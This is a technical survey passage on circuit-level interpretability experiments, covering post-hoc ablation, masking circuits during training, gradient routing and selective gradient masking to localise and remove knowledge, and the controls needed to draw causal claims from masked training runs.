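Post-hoc ablation can sometimes separate two competing circuits cleanly. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied a two-layer transformer with one head per layer. Its input is four pairs of tokens followed by the first token of another pair, and it has to predict the second. Some tokens are common and have a usual partner that the network can memorise. The others are rare and get new random embeddings in every sequence, so the network can complete their pairs only from the context.

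Under simplifying assumptions, Musat and colleagues describe the relevant weights as a combination of 28 directions, each with a simple function. They prove that if the weights start as such a combination, they remain one throughout training. Only four directions grow much. Three correspond to previous-token attention, matching and output, which together form an induction head. The fourth maps a token directly to its memorised partner.

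Researchers removed everything from a trained model except chosen directions. The in-context test uses only rare tokens. The in-weights test uses only common tokens and leaves the correct pair out of the sequence.

| What remains | Training loss | In-context accuracy | In-weights accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 1.41 | 77% | 22% |
| All four directions | 1.06 | 76% | 14% |
| Three induction directions | 1.03 | 75% | 10% |
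| Memorised-partner direction | 4.34 | 1% | 99% |

Removing any one of the three induction directions as well reduced in-context accuracy to 5% or less. The table therefore identifies which weights perform each function. One circuit can also hide what another can do. The memorised-partner direction alone gives almost perfect accuracy, but accuracy falls to 14% when the induction head is present, presumably because the head copies a wrong token from the sequence.

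The table does not show how the circuits affected each other's development. Removing the memorised-partner direction from the four lowers the loss slightly, from 1.06 to 1.03, so one might conclude that it hardly matters. But it could still have slowed the induction head during training. Musat and colleagues prove that once the network has fully memorised the usual partners, the gradient that reaches the induction head shrinks by approximately the factor

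$$f_r+(1-f_r)\,f_v$$

where $f_r$ is the share of queries with rare tokens and $f_v$ is the share of common queries whose partner in this sequence is not the usual one. The gradient is proportional to the prediction error, which is close to zero wherever the memorised answer is correct. If $f_r$ and $f_v$ are both 0.1, the factor is 0.19, so the induction head receives less than a fifth of its usual signal. The model in the table trained with 90% rare tokens. Its factor was therefore at least 0.9, and the competition in it was probably weak.

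One could test this by masking the memorised-partner direction, holding it at zero during training, and measuring how much sooner the induction head forms. Musat and colleagues constrained training for a different purpose. After every update, they removed everything except the four directions, and learning proceeded much as before. This shows the network can learn both functions without the other directions, but it doesn't show how either circuit would develop alone, because both were present throughout.

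In Musat and colleagues' experiments with three layers and one head per layer, an induction circuit could use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 tended to win only if a weight belonging to the circuit in layers 2 and 3 also started out large. They suggest that this weight strengthens the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which then holds back the one in layers 1 and 3. If so, masking one circuit could change which of the other two wins.

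Circuits that share a part can cooperate or compete. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 shares a previous-token head with the circuit in layers 1 and 3, and the two appear to cooperate. The circuit in layers 1 and 3 also shares an output direction with the circuit in layers 2 and 3, but these two compete because they require the third layer to match different things.

### Weight forgetting

In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) suppressed the in-weights strategy during training by repeatedly erasing what the network had stored. Their main model, a small version of BERT, has to treat a word as a noun or an adjective. It can memorise each word's class in its weights or infer it from the word's place in the sentence. To test inference from context alone, they replaced the words' embeddings with random vectors, which contain no information about the class.

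In ordinary training, accuracy on these unseen words peaked early and then fell to zero. With most training distributions, the model still used context to some extent for familiar words. Anand and colleagues then gave all the embeddings new random values every 1,000 steps, a method called active forgetting. The model could no longer rely on memorised classes and reached near-perfect accuracy on unseen words.

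Memorisation may have been driving out the in-context strategy. But the resets also constantly train the rest of the network on random embeddings, which are what the test uses, and this could explain the result instead. In ordinary training, the embeddings of nouns and adjectives move into separate clusters far from their random starting values. Accuracy on unseen words disappears as this happens, which fits both explanations.

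An experiment with GPT-2 suggests that practice alone can teach a model to reason with unseen tokens. Anand and colleagues fine-tuned the large version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps. At each step, they replaced about 10% of the tokens with random embeddings and restored the original embeddings afterwards. The model's accuracy on simple syllogisms containing an unseen token rose from 2% to 92.7%, while its accuracy with familiar tokens hardly changed. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text did not produce this improvement.

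In the small BERT model, they also tried stopping the resets partway through training. The model then memorised common words but still used context for rare and unseen ones. Stopping early did not always work, and they searched for the settings that worked best. In a second task, a small GPT-style model labels tokens from examples. They reset its embeddings only during the first 8,000 steps. The model kept its in-context ability on unseen tokens, and its use of stored associations for common tokens reached about 90% of the usual level.

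Both strategies may have survived in Anand and colleagues' models because of the order in which the models learned them. The models had a well-established in-context strategy before they could memorise anything for long, whereas in Singh and colleagues' network a fully formed hybrid strategy prevented in-context learning from appearing. The embeddings of rare words also stayed close to their random starting values after the resets stopped, so Anand and colleagues' models kept getting some practice with words that looked unfamiliar.

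## Assigning a function to chosen components before training

To clamp a circuit from the first training step, a researcher has to know which components it will occupy, but in an ordinary run she can find this out only after the circuit has formed. An earlier run is an unreliable guide. In the toy model of *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026), the random initial weights determine which attention head ends up with each of three features. The chance that a given feature has a head to itself is 4/9, as expected if each feature landed in one of three heads at random. Even with identical initial weights, a mask can move the circuit elsewhere, as when Singh and colleagues switched off three previous-token heads and in-context learning still emerged. Transplanting finished weights from another run would fix the circuit's location, but those weights may fit the new network badly.

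The alternative is to choose where a function will be located before training. *Localization By Design via Semantic Dropout Masks*, an essay by guydar proposing an untested method, calls this localisation by design and defines localisation as isolating all the weights that correspond to a behavior and no others. The methods below either let chosen data train only chosen components or give that data its own components. The researcher removes those components after training. Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues (2025) instead used sparse training in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, with gates that learned to pick the most relevant heads and neurons for each input. The resulting circuits were more compact, but the researchers still had to search for them after training.

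### Two languages and two blocks of neurons

Suppose a network has two blocks of neurons, E and S, and trains on English and Spanish text. Gradient routing, the method of Cloud and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Every text passes through both blocks, and the network predicts from their combined output.
2. The training code computes the loss as usual.
3. On Spanish text, the code multiplies the gradient through block E by 0, so the error trains only S. On English text, it can do the same to S.
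4. After training, the researcher sets the output of S to zero.

Step 3 is the stop-gradient formula from earlier, with $g$ now depending on the text.

In practice, some Spanish text will have no label. Let $e$ and $s$ be what the two blocks contribute to the right answer on Spanish text, with a target of 1, a loss of $\tfrac12(1-e-s)^2$ and both starting at 0. If a fraction $q$ of the Spanish text is unlabelled and therefore trains both blocks,

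$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 1-e-s, \qquad \frac{de}{dt} = q\,(1-e-s)$$

Training ends at $s = 1/(1+q)$ and $e = q/(1+q)$. With $q=0.2$, block E ends up with a sixth of the function, which remains after the researcher removes S. If she had instead discarded the labelled Spanish text and trained on the rest, the network would have learned Spanish more slowly but would eventually have learned it completely. Routing leaves less Spanish behind because S removes most of the error that would otherwise have trained E.

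Removing S can also hurt performance on English text, even if S was never trained on any. Suppose S adds 0.3 to the right answer on English text, perhaps because it responds to names that occur in both languages. Block E then learns to supply only the remaining 0.7, so the English output falls to 0.7 when S is removed.

For their own two-block experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress each image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and reconstruct the image from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the other, with a penalty that kept the numbers small. To check the separation, they trained an additional decoder on the second half alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation doesn't happen by itself, since an ordinary network trained on only one set of digits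 learns an encoding that also works well for the other.

### Routing in language models

Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to confine what it learned from stories that mention forests or trees to extra neurons in some layers. On selected tokens of these stories, they reduced the learning rate of the original neurons, sometimes below zero. They then deleted the extra neurons and fine-tuned the model briefly on other stories. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this method removed more of the model's ability to predict such stories than leaving the labelled ones out of training did. It also raised the loss on other stories, and the increase grew with the amount of text trained at the altered learning rates.

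A test on a model with 0.7 billion parameters was less selective. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Removing those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 nats on virology text but by 1.94 nats on ordinary web text, so the model also relied heavily on them for general text. The difference they report as evidence of localisation appeared only after they retrained the model for 32 steps on web text and then for up to 20 steps on two virology documents. The loss was then 0.18 nats above its original level on virology text and 0.03 nats above it on web text.

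### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, traced part of the problem to where gradient routing applies its mask. Blocking the gradient at a neuron's activation stops the weights that feed the neuron from learning. The weights that carry its output onward can still change, so target text can still alter the rest of the network. The block also stops the gradient from reaching earlier layers through that neuron, which disrupts their learning.

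Their version, selective gradient masking, computes every gradient normally and then discards the updates to weights outside the assigned part. It handles three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | Whole network | Assigned part only |
| Labelled as other | Assigned part set to zero | Everything else |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All |

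The second row addresses the English problem in the example above, because the network gets regular practice at working without the assigned part.

In their larger experiment, a model with 254 million parameters trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The target was biology, which made up 3.7% of the text, and the assigned part was one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. Shilov and colleagues compared it with two filtered runs, one without biology articles and one that also left out medicine, chemistry and earth science. They converted each final loss into the share of an ordinary run's compute that would have reached it:

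| Run | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective masking, after removal | 1% | 62% | 95% |
| Biology filtered out | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Biology and related subjects filtered out | 4% | 33% | 115% |

The filtered runs exceed 100% because they used the freed compute to train on other articles. Selective masking removed slightly more biology than either filter and kept more of the related subjects than the strict filter. On general knowledge, it lost the equivalent of about 5% of the compute relative to the ordinary run, and more relative to the filtered runs.

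But the model was poor at biology even before the removal, when its biology loss matched that of an ordinary run with 15% of the compute. One head and 64 neurons per layer apparently could not learn the subject properly on their own. In a looser variant, the assigned part had 256 neurons per layer, and biology text could also train the embeddings and the MLP output weights. This model's biology loss matched that of an ordinary run with 70% of the compute before removal and 12% afterwards, so it learned far more biology but also kept more of it.

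*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes the same trade-off in a model with a large core and a small module for each specialised subject. Letting specialised text update the core more often makes the model better at the subject but separates the subject less cleanly.

### Memorization Sinks

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (*Memorization Sinks*, 2025) wanted to confine word-for-word memorisation of repeated training documents to one group of MLP neurons. They first tried gradient masking, so that this group learned only from repeated stories and the other group learned only from the rest.

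The model trained this way predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model even with all its neurons in place, because the general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. Removing the memorisation neurons made its predictions even worse, and this damage grew as training went on. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to co-adaptation. The memorisation neurons are active on every text, so their output affects what the other neurons learn. They prove that, in a simple linear network, removing the memorisation neuron does not recover the network that would have developed without the memorised example.

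The paper's own method masks different neurons in the forward pass depending on the document. In the small experiments, 70% of the MLP neurons are shared and are trained on every document. The remaining 30% form a pool of "sinks". Each document's identifier switches on a fixed 30% of this pool and leaves the rest at zero. A repeated document therefore activates the same sinks every time, while most other documents activate a largely different set. All sinks are off during evaluation.

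Ghosal and colleagues rely on forgetting to limit memorisation in the shared neurons, which are still able to memorise in this design. Between two appearances of a document, the shared neurons train on many others, which partly overwrites what was specific to that document. The sinks change less in between, so they keep more of it. When the document next appears, the sinks already predict much of it, which leaves less error to train the shared neurons. The shared neurons retain general patterns because those recur across documents.

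They tested this on 100 stories repeated 128 times among 20,000 others. An ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories fell almost to zero. With the sinks removed, the new model's loss on the repeated stories was about two thirds that of a model that had not memorised them, and its loss on new stories was close to the ordinary model's.

They also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 and 2 billion tokens, mostly web text. Removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. Performance on new stories was again comparable to that of models trained the ordinary way. So the method avoids most of the general cost of gradient masking, but a substantial part of the memorisation stays in the shared neurons.

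### What keeps the function in place, and what leaks

With perfect labels and strict masking, the target text can train only the assigned part. It is harder to explain why the rest of the network doesn't learn the function from unlabelled target text. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption: the labelled text creates useful features in the assigned part, those features also help to predict related text, and the remaining error is then too small for the rest of the network to learn the same features.

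There is some evidence that a component assigned certain data during training also learns related data that was not routed to it. Cloud and colleagues routed the token "California" to one entry of the residual stream, and the tokens most closely aligned with that entry then included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They also compared routing with DEMix, in which each type of data runs only through its own module. When labels were incomplete, removing the DEMix module for the target text did not raise the loss on that text. The module had been switched off on unlabelled target text, so it could not reduce the error there.

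As guydar points out, the same shared forward pass can also make one behavior's parameters depend on another's, because in gradient routing every input passes through all the parameters and the mask controls only which of them change. Running the assigned part on more text helps it absorb unlabelled examples, but also gives the rest of the network more opportunity to rely on it.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much gets through in a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target. Leakage compares the model after removal with ordinary models that trained on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish:

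$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that give an ordinary model the same Spanish loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the masked run}}$$

A leakage of 1 means that unlabelled text improved the remaining network as much as it would have improved an ordinary one. In one run, 144 million unlabelled tokens had the effect that 965,000 would have had on an ordinary network, a leakage of 0.007. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, and was higher in smaller models.

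These figures may be too low. Removing components can make a model assign extremely small probabilities to Spanish words, which raises the loss even if the model retains some information about which word is likely. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other measurements by training one adjustment for each token in the vocabulary, but they omitted this correction here to simplify the comparison between model sizes.

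The mechanism is also less certain than the low leakage suggests. Shilov and colleagues measured the size of each gradient relative to the weights it would change. Spanish text produced much larger updates in the assigned part than English text did, as absorption predicts, but both languages produced updates of similar size in the other weights. They suspect that the direction of these updates matters as well as their size.

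Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, routed unwanted behavior into small modules added to pretrained language models of up to 32 billion parameters. They separate two effects that Cloud and colleagues' account combines. The assigned part may reduce the error, which makes every update smaller, or it may take a larger share of each update. They call only the second effect absorption. The two-block example has only the first effect, since each unlabelled Spanish text trains E and S equally. Ward, Hu and colleagues consider their evidence for absorption weak, because gradient sizes did not differ much between the modules in exploratory tests.

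### How quickly the function returns

Further training can also test whether the function is gone, because a network that has only lost access to it should recover it quickly. Lo and others found that pruned models relearn concepts very fast, and the early version of gradient routing was not clearly better. With every forest story labelled, and after correcting for the general damage, Cloud and colleagues' model resisted retraining on 64 such stories about as well as a model treated with RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's representations of the target text.

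Selective gradient masking did much better. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of their Wikipedia models on an equal mixture of biology and other articles, until the biology loss reached that of the ordinary model:

| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, then RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Biology filtered out | 325 | 85 million |
| Biology and related subjects filtered out | 350 | 92 million |
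| Selective masking, after removal | 350 | 92 million |

The original training set contained about 137 million biology tokens, so relearning took roughly two thirds as much biology text as the ordinary model had trained on.

The masked model was slightly worse than the filtered ones on general knowledge, which could also have slowed its relearning. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with earlier checkpoints of the filtered runs, chosen to have about the same general loss as the masked model. The masked model then took about as long to relearn biology as the checkpoint from the run with only biology filtered out. Its biology loss fell faster at first, which they interpret as a sign that some of the knowledge had been removed only superficially.

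Ghosal and colleagues leave testing whether their method resists adversarial extraction to future work. The shared neurons keep part of the memorised text, so their model would probably relearn the text faster than a model that had never encountered the repeated documents.

### Does this isolate a circuit?

The Wikipedia experiment gives the best reason to call this isolation. Removing a small, pre-chosen part left the model slightly worse at biology than filtering did, the effect was spread over many biology words, and recovery took about two thirds as much biology text as the ordinary model had trained on. Methods that search a finished network for the right components have not achieved this. Ghosal and colleagues tried two such methods on their repeated stories, and both did more general damage there than when removing memorised strings of random tokens.

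That comparison also shows why we can learn little about ordinary networks from the result. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that an ordinary model memorises natural text using some of the same mechanisms it uses for language in general, and they prove that training is biased towards such overlap in a simplified setting. Gradient routing and its successors prevent or reduce this overlap. The researcher chose which components would hold the function, whereas an ordinary run might have spread it across the network or built it from parts that also do other work.

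The function that develops in the assigned part may also differ from the one in an ordinarily trained model. The strictly masked model was already weak at biology before the removal, so the computations it had confined were not those of a model that is good at the subject. Biology is also a whole subject, and probably involves many circuits. Routing assigns *data* to components, and anything that helps predict those data can develop there. The assigned part needn't contain everything the network uses on biology text, because the rest of the network can supply grammar and general vocabulary.

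A researcher could try to assign a narrower function, such as copying, to two chosen heads, one in an early layer and one in a later layer, by routing every token that completes a repeated pair to them. Şahin and colleagues' rule already identifies these tokens. It missed near-copies, which would be unlabelled target text, so the experiment would also test absorption. If the two heads became a working induction circuit, the researcher would know its location from the first training step.

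Clamping those two heads to zero throughout training would add little, however. The labelled tokens could then train nothing, so the run would amount to loss masking in a slightly smaller network. Routing is useful because it lets the function develop and influence the rest of the network before the researcher removes it. Comparing the network after the removal with one trained under loss masking would show how much the presence of copying had changed the other components. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the two networks differ in the case of a single memorised example.

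## From a masked run to a causal claim: the premises

If an ability never appears in a masked run, a researcher may infer that the circuit is necessary for learning it. If the ability appears anyway, she may infer that the circuit is not necessary. Both inferences rest on the same five premises:

1. The mask removed the whole function.
2. The mask removed nothing else that affects the ability.
3. The masked and ordinary runs otherwise had the same capacity and training signal.
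4. Training lasted long enough.
5. The result holds for other random seeds and model sizes.

When a premise fails, it usually undermines only one of the two inferences:

| What went wrong | Inference it undermines | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the function survived | "Not necessary" | Test the function by behavior, mask at several strengths, evaluate with the mask on and off |
| The mask removed something else | "Necessary" | Mask random components of equal size, mask another task's circuit |
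| The masked run had less capacity or signal | "Necessary" | Mask random components of equal size, match compute and data |
| The masked run had extra training or help | "Not necessary" | Match compute and data |
| Training stopped too early | "Necessary" | Train longer, change the learning-rate schedule, lift the mask later |
| The result depends on the seed or model size | Both | Repeat the runs |

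The second row has an exception. If the mask also blocks a competing strategy, the ability may appear without a circuit it would need in ordinary training.

The conclusion also has to specify whether "circuit" means particular components or the function they perform. If other heads compensate for the masked components, those components were not necessary, but the function may have been.

### Removing the function and nothing else

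A mask can be too narrow or too broad, and recent work on trained models suggests that it is hard to avoid both. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits behind six tasks, including addition and Boolean logic, in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They identified a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task and kept the parts that recurred in at least half of those circuits. The recurring parts typically covered 88.6% of an example's circuit when the parts were whole attention heads and MLP layers, but only 3.9% when they were single MLP neurons.

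The neurons were far more specific to their task, however. Ablating a task's own heads and layers lowered its accuracy by 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's did. For neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. With a second method of finding circuits, the differences were 5.4 points for heads and layers and 26.8 for neurons. So a mask on heads and layers would cover most of the circuit but also parts that other tasks need. A mask on a fixed set of neurons would be more selective, but it would miss most of the neurons that any one example uses.

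Li and Subramani also compared each circuit with a random set of components outside it, with the same number of heads and MLP layers. On five of the six tasks, ablating the circuit did clearly more harm than ablating the random set, but ablating another task's circuit typically did about as much harm as ablating the task's own. A random mask therefore controls for lost capacity, but it can't show that the circuit is specific to the task. In one Llama model, 14 of the 17 components that all six circuits shared were MLP layers, which probably do general-purpose work. A stricter control for a training experiment would mask the circuit for an unrelated task and check that the ability still appears.

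The two methods also found different circuits for the same task. Their circuits of heads and layers shared 23% of their combined members, while the first method's circuits for two *different* tasks shared 56%. Masked runs based on the two methods may therefore test quite different things.

### When patching and ablation disagree

Researchers often identify a circuit by activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with the one it has on a different input and checks whether the answer changes. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows why patching and ablation can give different results for the same component. Patching measures how much the component's contribution differs between the two inputs, whereas ablation measures its contribution on one of them.

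Suppose a network answers "yes" if a score is positive and "no" if it is negative. On input X, two components contribute −0.5 each and the score is −1. On input Y, they contribute 1 each and the score is 2. Patching one component from Y into X raises X's score by 1.5, to 0.5, so the answer changes. Ablating it raises the score only to −0.5, so the answer stays the same. Patching suggests that either component can determine the answer, and ablation suggests that neither matters.

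Khemais found a similar disagreement in a small transformer trained on a synthetic recall task. Patching the output of one MLP layer changed the answer in 85% of cases, but the network still got 57% of answers right when the same output was ablated.

Either component could compensate for the other in a masked run, so it is safer to simultaneously mask every component that patching identifies and then test whether the function is gone.

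Another check is to evaluate the masked network with the mask off. If the ability improves without more training, the masked components have probably learned something through a path the mask left open. Masking at several strengths helps when complete removal is impossible, because an ability that relies on what is left of the function should decline as the mask gets stronger. Stronger masks usually also remove more capacity or training signal, so each strength needs its own random control.

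### Matching compute and training for long enough

*The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on the training schedule. Its networks, which have about 78,000 parameters, store key-value pairs from a noisy sequence in a matrix and must recall which value went with which key. In some runs, an extra operation called the orthogonalized read evens out the strength of the matrix's directions before the network reads from it.

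A run either stays at about 3% accuracy or suddenly rises above 90%. Under the original learning-rate schedule, 9 of 16 runs with the extra operation learned the task within 2,000 steps, compared with 3 of 16 without it. But when the learning rate fell more slowly, 11 of the 16 runs without the operation succeeded within 2,000 steps, and 13 by step 4,000. Most of the runs that had seemed unable to learn the task were just slow under the original schedule.

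A causal claim also depends on what the experimenter holds equal between runs. The extra operation made each training step take about six times as much computation. With a constant learning rate and equal computing time, 14 of 16 runs without it learned the task, compared with 13 of 16 with it. Matching computing time is right for deciding whether a technique is worth the extra computation, but for a causal claim about a circuit, it is usually better to match the number of updates and the data.

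A network with low accuracy may also have learned part of the task. Aquino-Michaels could decode about 52% of the stored pairs from the matrices of networks that answered about 3% of questions correctly. The networks had stored many of the pairs but had not learned to retrieve them. A masked run that ends at chance may similarly lack only one step, and examining its internal activations can reveal this.

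Another test is to lift the mask and continue training. If the ability appears soon afterwards, the rest of the network could probably already support it, and the mask was preventing it. If it doesn't appear, the result is ambiguous, because the mask may have done lasting damage, or the network may have settled on a different strategy, as Singh and colleagues saw when they continued training networks that had learned the hybrid strategy.

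### How many runs a claim needs

When runs either succeed completely or fail completely, a single pair of runs is weak evidence. Suppose that each run succeeds with probability 9/16, independently of the others, and that the mask has no effect at all. The ordinary run will still succeed while the masked run fails in

$$\frac{9}{16}\times\frac{7}{16}\approx 25\%$$

of such comparisons. An experimenter with one seed per condition would then wrongly conclude a quarter of the time that the circuit is necessary.

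The two inferences also need different amounts of evidence. One successful masked run shows that a network can learn without the circuit, provided the mask was complete, but no number of failed runs rules this out. After 16 failures in 16 masked runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is still 17% per run.

Claims that a circuit is necessary are also more likely to fail when model size changes, because a larger network has more components that could compensate for the masked one. Claims that a circuit is unnecessary may fail on harder tasks that only larger models can do.

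### The replacement value shapes the network

The choice of replacement value affects only the measurement when a circuit is masked after training, but during training it affects what all the other components learn, so a small difference in the value can change the outcome completely.

In the product model from earlier, the output is $abc$ and the target is 1. After training, replacing $a$ with 0 gives a loss of 0.5, and replacing it with 0.01 gives nearly the same loss, 0.49. As before, holding $a$ at 0 throughout training stops all learning. If $a$ is held at 0.01 instead, $b$ and $c$ grow until each is close to 10 and the loss approaches 0, but this takes more than seven times as long as ordinary training.

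The network has therefore adapted to a value of $a$ that would have been very damaging if imposed after training. But it is also a different network, because $b$ and $c$ would each have been close to 1 in the ordinary run. Its success shows that the task can be learned with $a$ fixed at 0.01, but it is little evidence of how $b$ and $c$ develop when $a$ is trained too.

The network can adapt more easily when a component's output is added to the others. If the next layer multiplies the fixed value $v$ by a weight $w$ and adds a bias $\beta$, the masked component contributes the constant $wv$, which the layer can cancel by changing its bias to $\beta-wv$. An unfamiliar constant may therefore slow learning at first but do little lasting harm. A very large value still matters, because many networks rescale the residual stream before each layer, and rescaling a stream that contains a large constant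 would shrink everything else.

The spoofing problem that Li and Janson describe then applies in reverse. The later layers have adapted to $v$, so turning the masked component back on gives them an input they never received in training. A drop in performance when the mask is removed therefore doesn't show that the component is harmful.

Li and Janson call an ablation total only if the replacement value is independent of the input. A value taken from a similar input can carry some of the information that the ablation should remove. Such a leak matters more in training, because the network can learn to use the leaked information over the whole run. Repeating a masked run with two constants, such as zero and the component's average in an ordinary run, would show whether the result depends on which constant is used.

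### A circuit that works like scaffolding

Imagine a circuit that does nothing useful in the finished network but had to exist for a while, like the scaffolding around a building. Let $s$ be the strength of this temporary circuit and $b$ the strength of the lasting circuit that carries out the ability. Suppose that

$$\frac{db}{dt}=(b+s)(1-b)$$

so that $b$ grows faster when either circuit is stronger, and stops growing at 1. Let $b$ start at 0. If $s$ is 0.1 for one unit of time and then disappears, $b$ has reached about 0.15 by then and continues to 0.9 by $t=4.9$. If $s$ is held at 0 throughout, $b$ never grows.

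A progress measure would show the temporary circuit rising and falling before the ability matured, but a bystander, a circuit that comes and goes without affecting anything, would produce the same curve. Only interventions during training separate the two:

| Experiment | Permanent part | Scaffold | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate after training | Ability falls | No effect | No effect |
| Track a progress measure | Rises and stays high | Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls |
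| Mask throughout training | Ability fails or comes late | Ability fails or comes late | No effect |
| Mask only late in training | Ability falls, perhaps temporarily | No effect | No effect |
| Mask early, then lift the mask | Ability comes late, if at all | Ability comes late, if at all | No effect |

A scaffold has a small ablation rise and a large training gap. Self-repair could produce the same pattern, but then a progress measure would show the circuit still active at the end of training.

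A masked run can also make a temporary circuit look necessary when it only saves time. If $b$ starts at 0.001 instead of 0, it reaches 0.9 at about $t=9.1$ even without the temporary circuit. If the masked run stopped at $t=5$, $b$ would be only 0.13.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a temporary aid of this kind in *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers*. They trained small transformers to recall the value paired with a key. Each attention score included a learned bias that depended on the distance between the tokens, and a gate controlled the strength of this bias. The table shows accuracy with the bias switched off, averaged over five seeds.

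| Use of the bias during training | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|
| Never | 9.1% |
| Throughout | 9.5% |
| Throughout, then 2,550 more steps without it | 17.8% |
| For 600 steps, then switched off | 9.7% |
| For 1,050 steps, then switched off | 29.3% |
| For 600 steps, then faded out over 450 | 73.4% |

The networks trained with the bias throughout reached 77.2% while it was on. A post-hoc ablation of those networks would suggest that the bias is a permanent part of the mechanism, but the last row shows that a network can learn to work without it. Switching the bias off abruptly at step 1,050 gave much lower accuracy than fading it out, even though both left the same number of training steps without it. So an abrupt mask can make a temporary aid to learning look like a permanent part of the mechanism.

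Yang and colleagues argue that the lasting circuit consolidated only after the bias had gone. But they took measurements 300 steps apart, so the heads that first appeared important at step 1,200 could have become important before the fade ended at step 1,050. The increase in attention to the correct value, which they first saw at step 1,500, is better evidence for their claim.

The evidence that the bias is *necessary* is also limited. The networks that never had it trained for only 3,600 steps, and some might have learned later or under another schedule. On a linear regression task, networks without the bias had a loss of 0.072, almost as good as the 0.065 for networks with the fading bias. The bias was also an addition to the architecture, so the experiment shows that scaffolding is possible, but not that ordinary networks develop it on their own.

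The orthogonalized read behaved more like a temporary aid that speeds up learning. Adding it to 12 finished networks that were still at chance rescued none of them. When Aquino-Michaels removed it gradually after each run had learned the task, 13 of 16 runs ended with a working network, as many as when it stayed in place. Across a range of task difficulties and learning rates, it increased the rate at which runs began to succeed about sixfold.

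A scaffold can also affect how reliably networks learn without changing how good the successful ones are. *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition* (2026) reports an example from a simulation of these brain cells. Networks that succeeded without the cells matched the final accuracy of those trained with them, and 80% of the networks trained with the cells kept full performance when the researchers removed the cells afterwards. The cells made training succeed more reliably, so comparing only the successful networks would have missed their benefit.

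### What the experiments cost

Singh and colleagues estimate that clamping takes roughly three times as much compute per iteration as a progress measure, because each training step needs a backward pass. They point out that clamping could still take less compute overall if the clamped network learns in less than a third of the ordinary number of iterations. That is possible when the clamp supplies a finished part of the circuit, but unlikely when the mask removes something, since the remaining network usually learns more slowly.

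The comparison also assumes that the progress measure runs at every iteration, but researchers normally run it at far fewer checkpoints. Suppose an ordinary run of 100,000 steps already exists. Running the measure on ten batches at each of 100 checkpoints takes 1,000 forward passes, while a masked run of the same length takes as much compute as 300,000 forward passes.

Controls increase the number of training runs. An ordinary run, a masked run, a random mask, a mask on another task's circuit, two other mask strengths and a run with the mask lifted make seven conditions, or 35 runs with five seeds each. That would take about four hours for the small network that Singh and colleagues trained in seven minutes on a laptop, but far more compute for a language model with a billion parameters, because each run would be a pretraining run.

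The result of the first masked run can shorten the list of checks. If the ability appeared, the researcher can skip the longer runs and most of the random masks, and focus on checking that the mask removed the circuit's function. If it did not, the researcher should start with random masks, longer training and more seeds.
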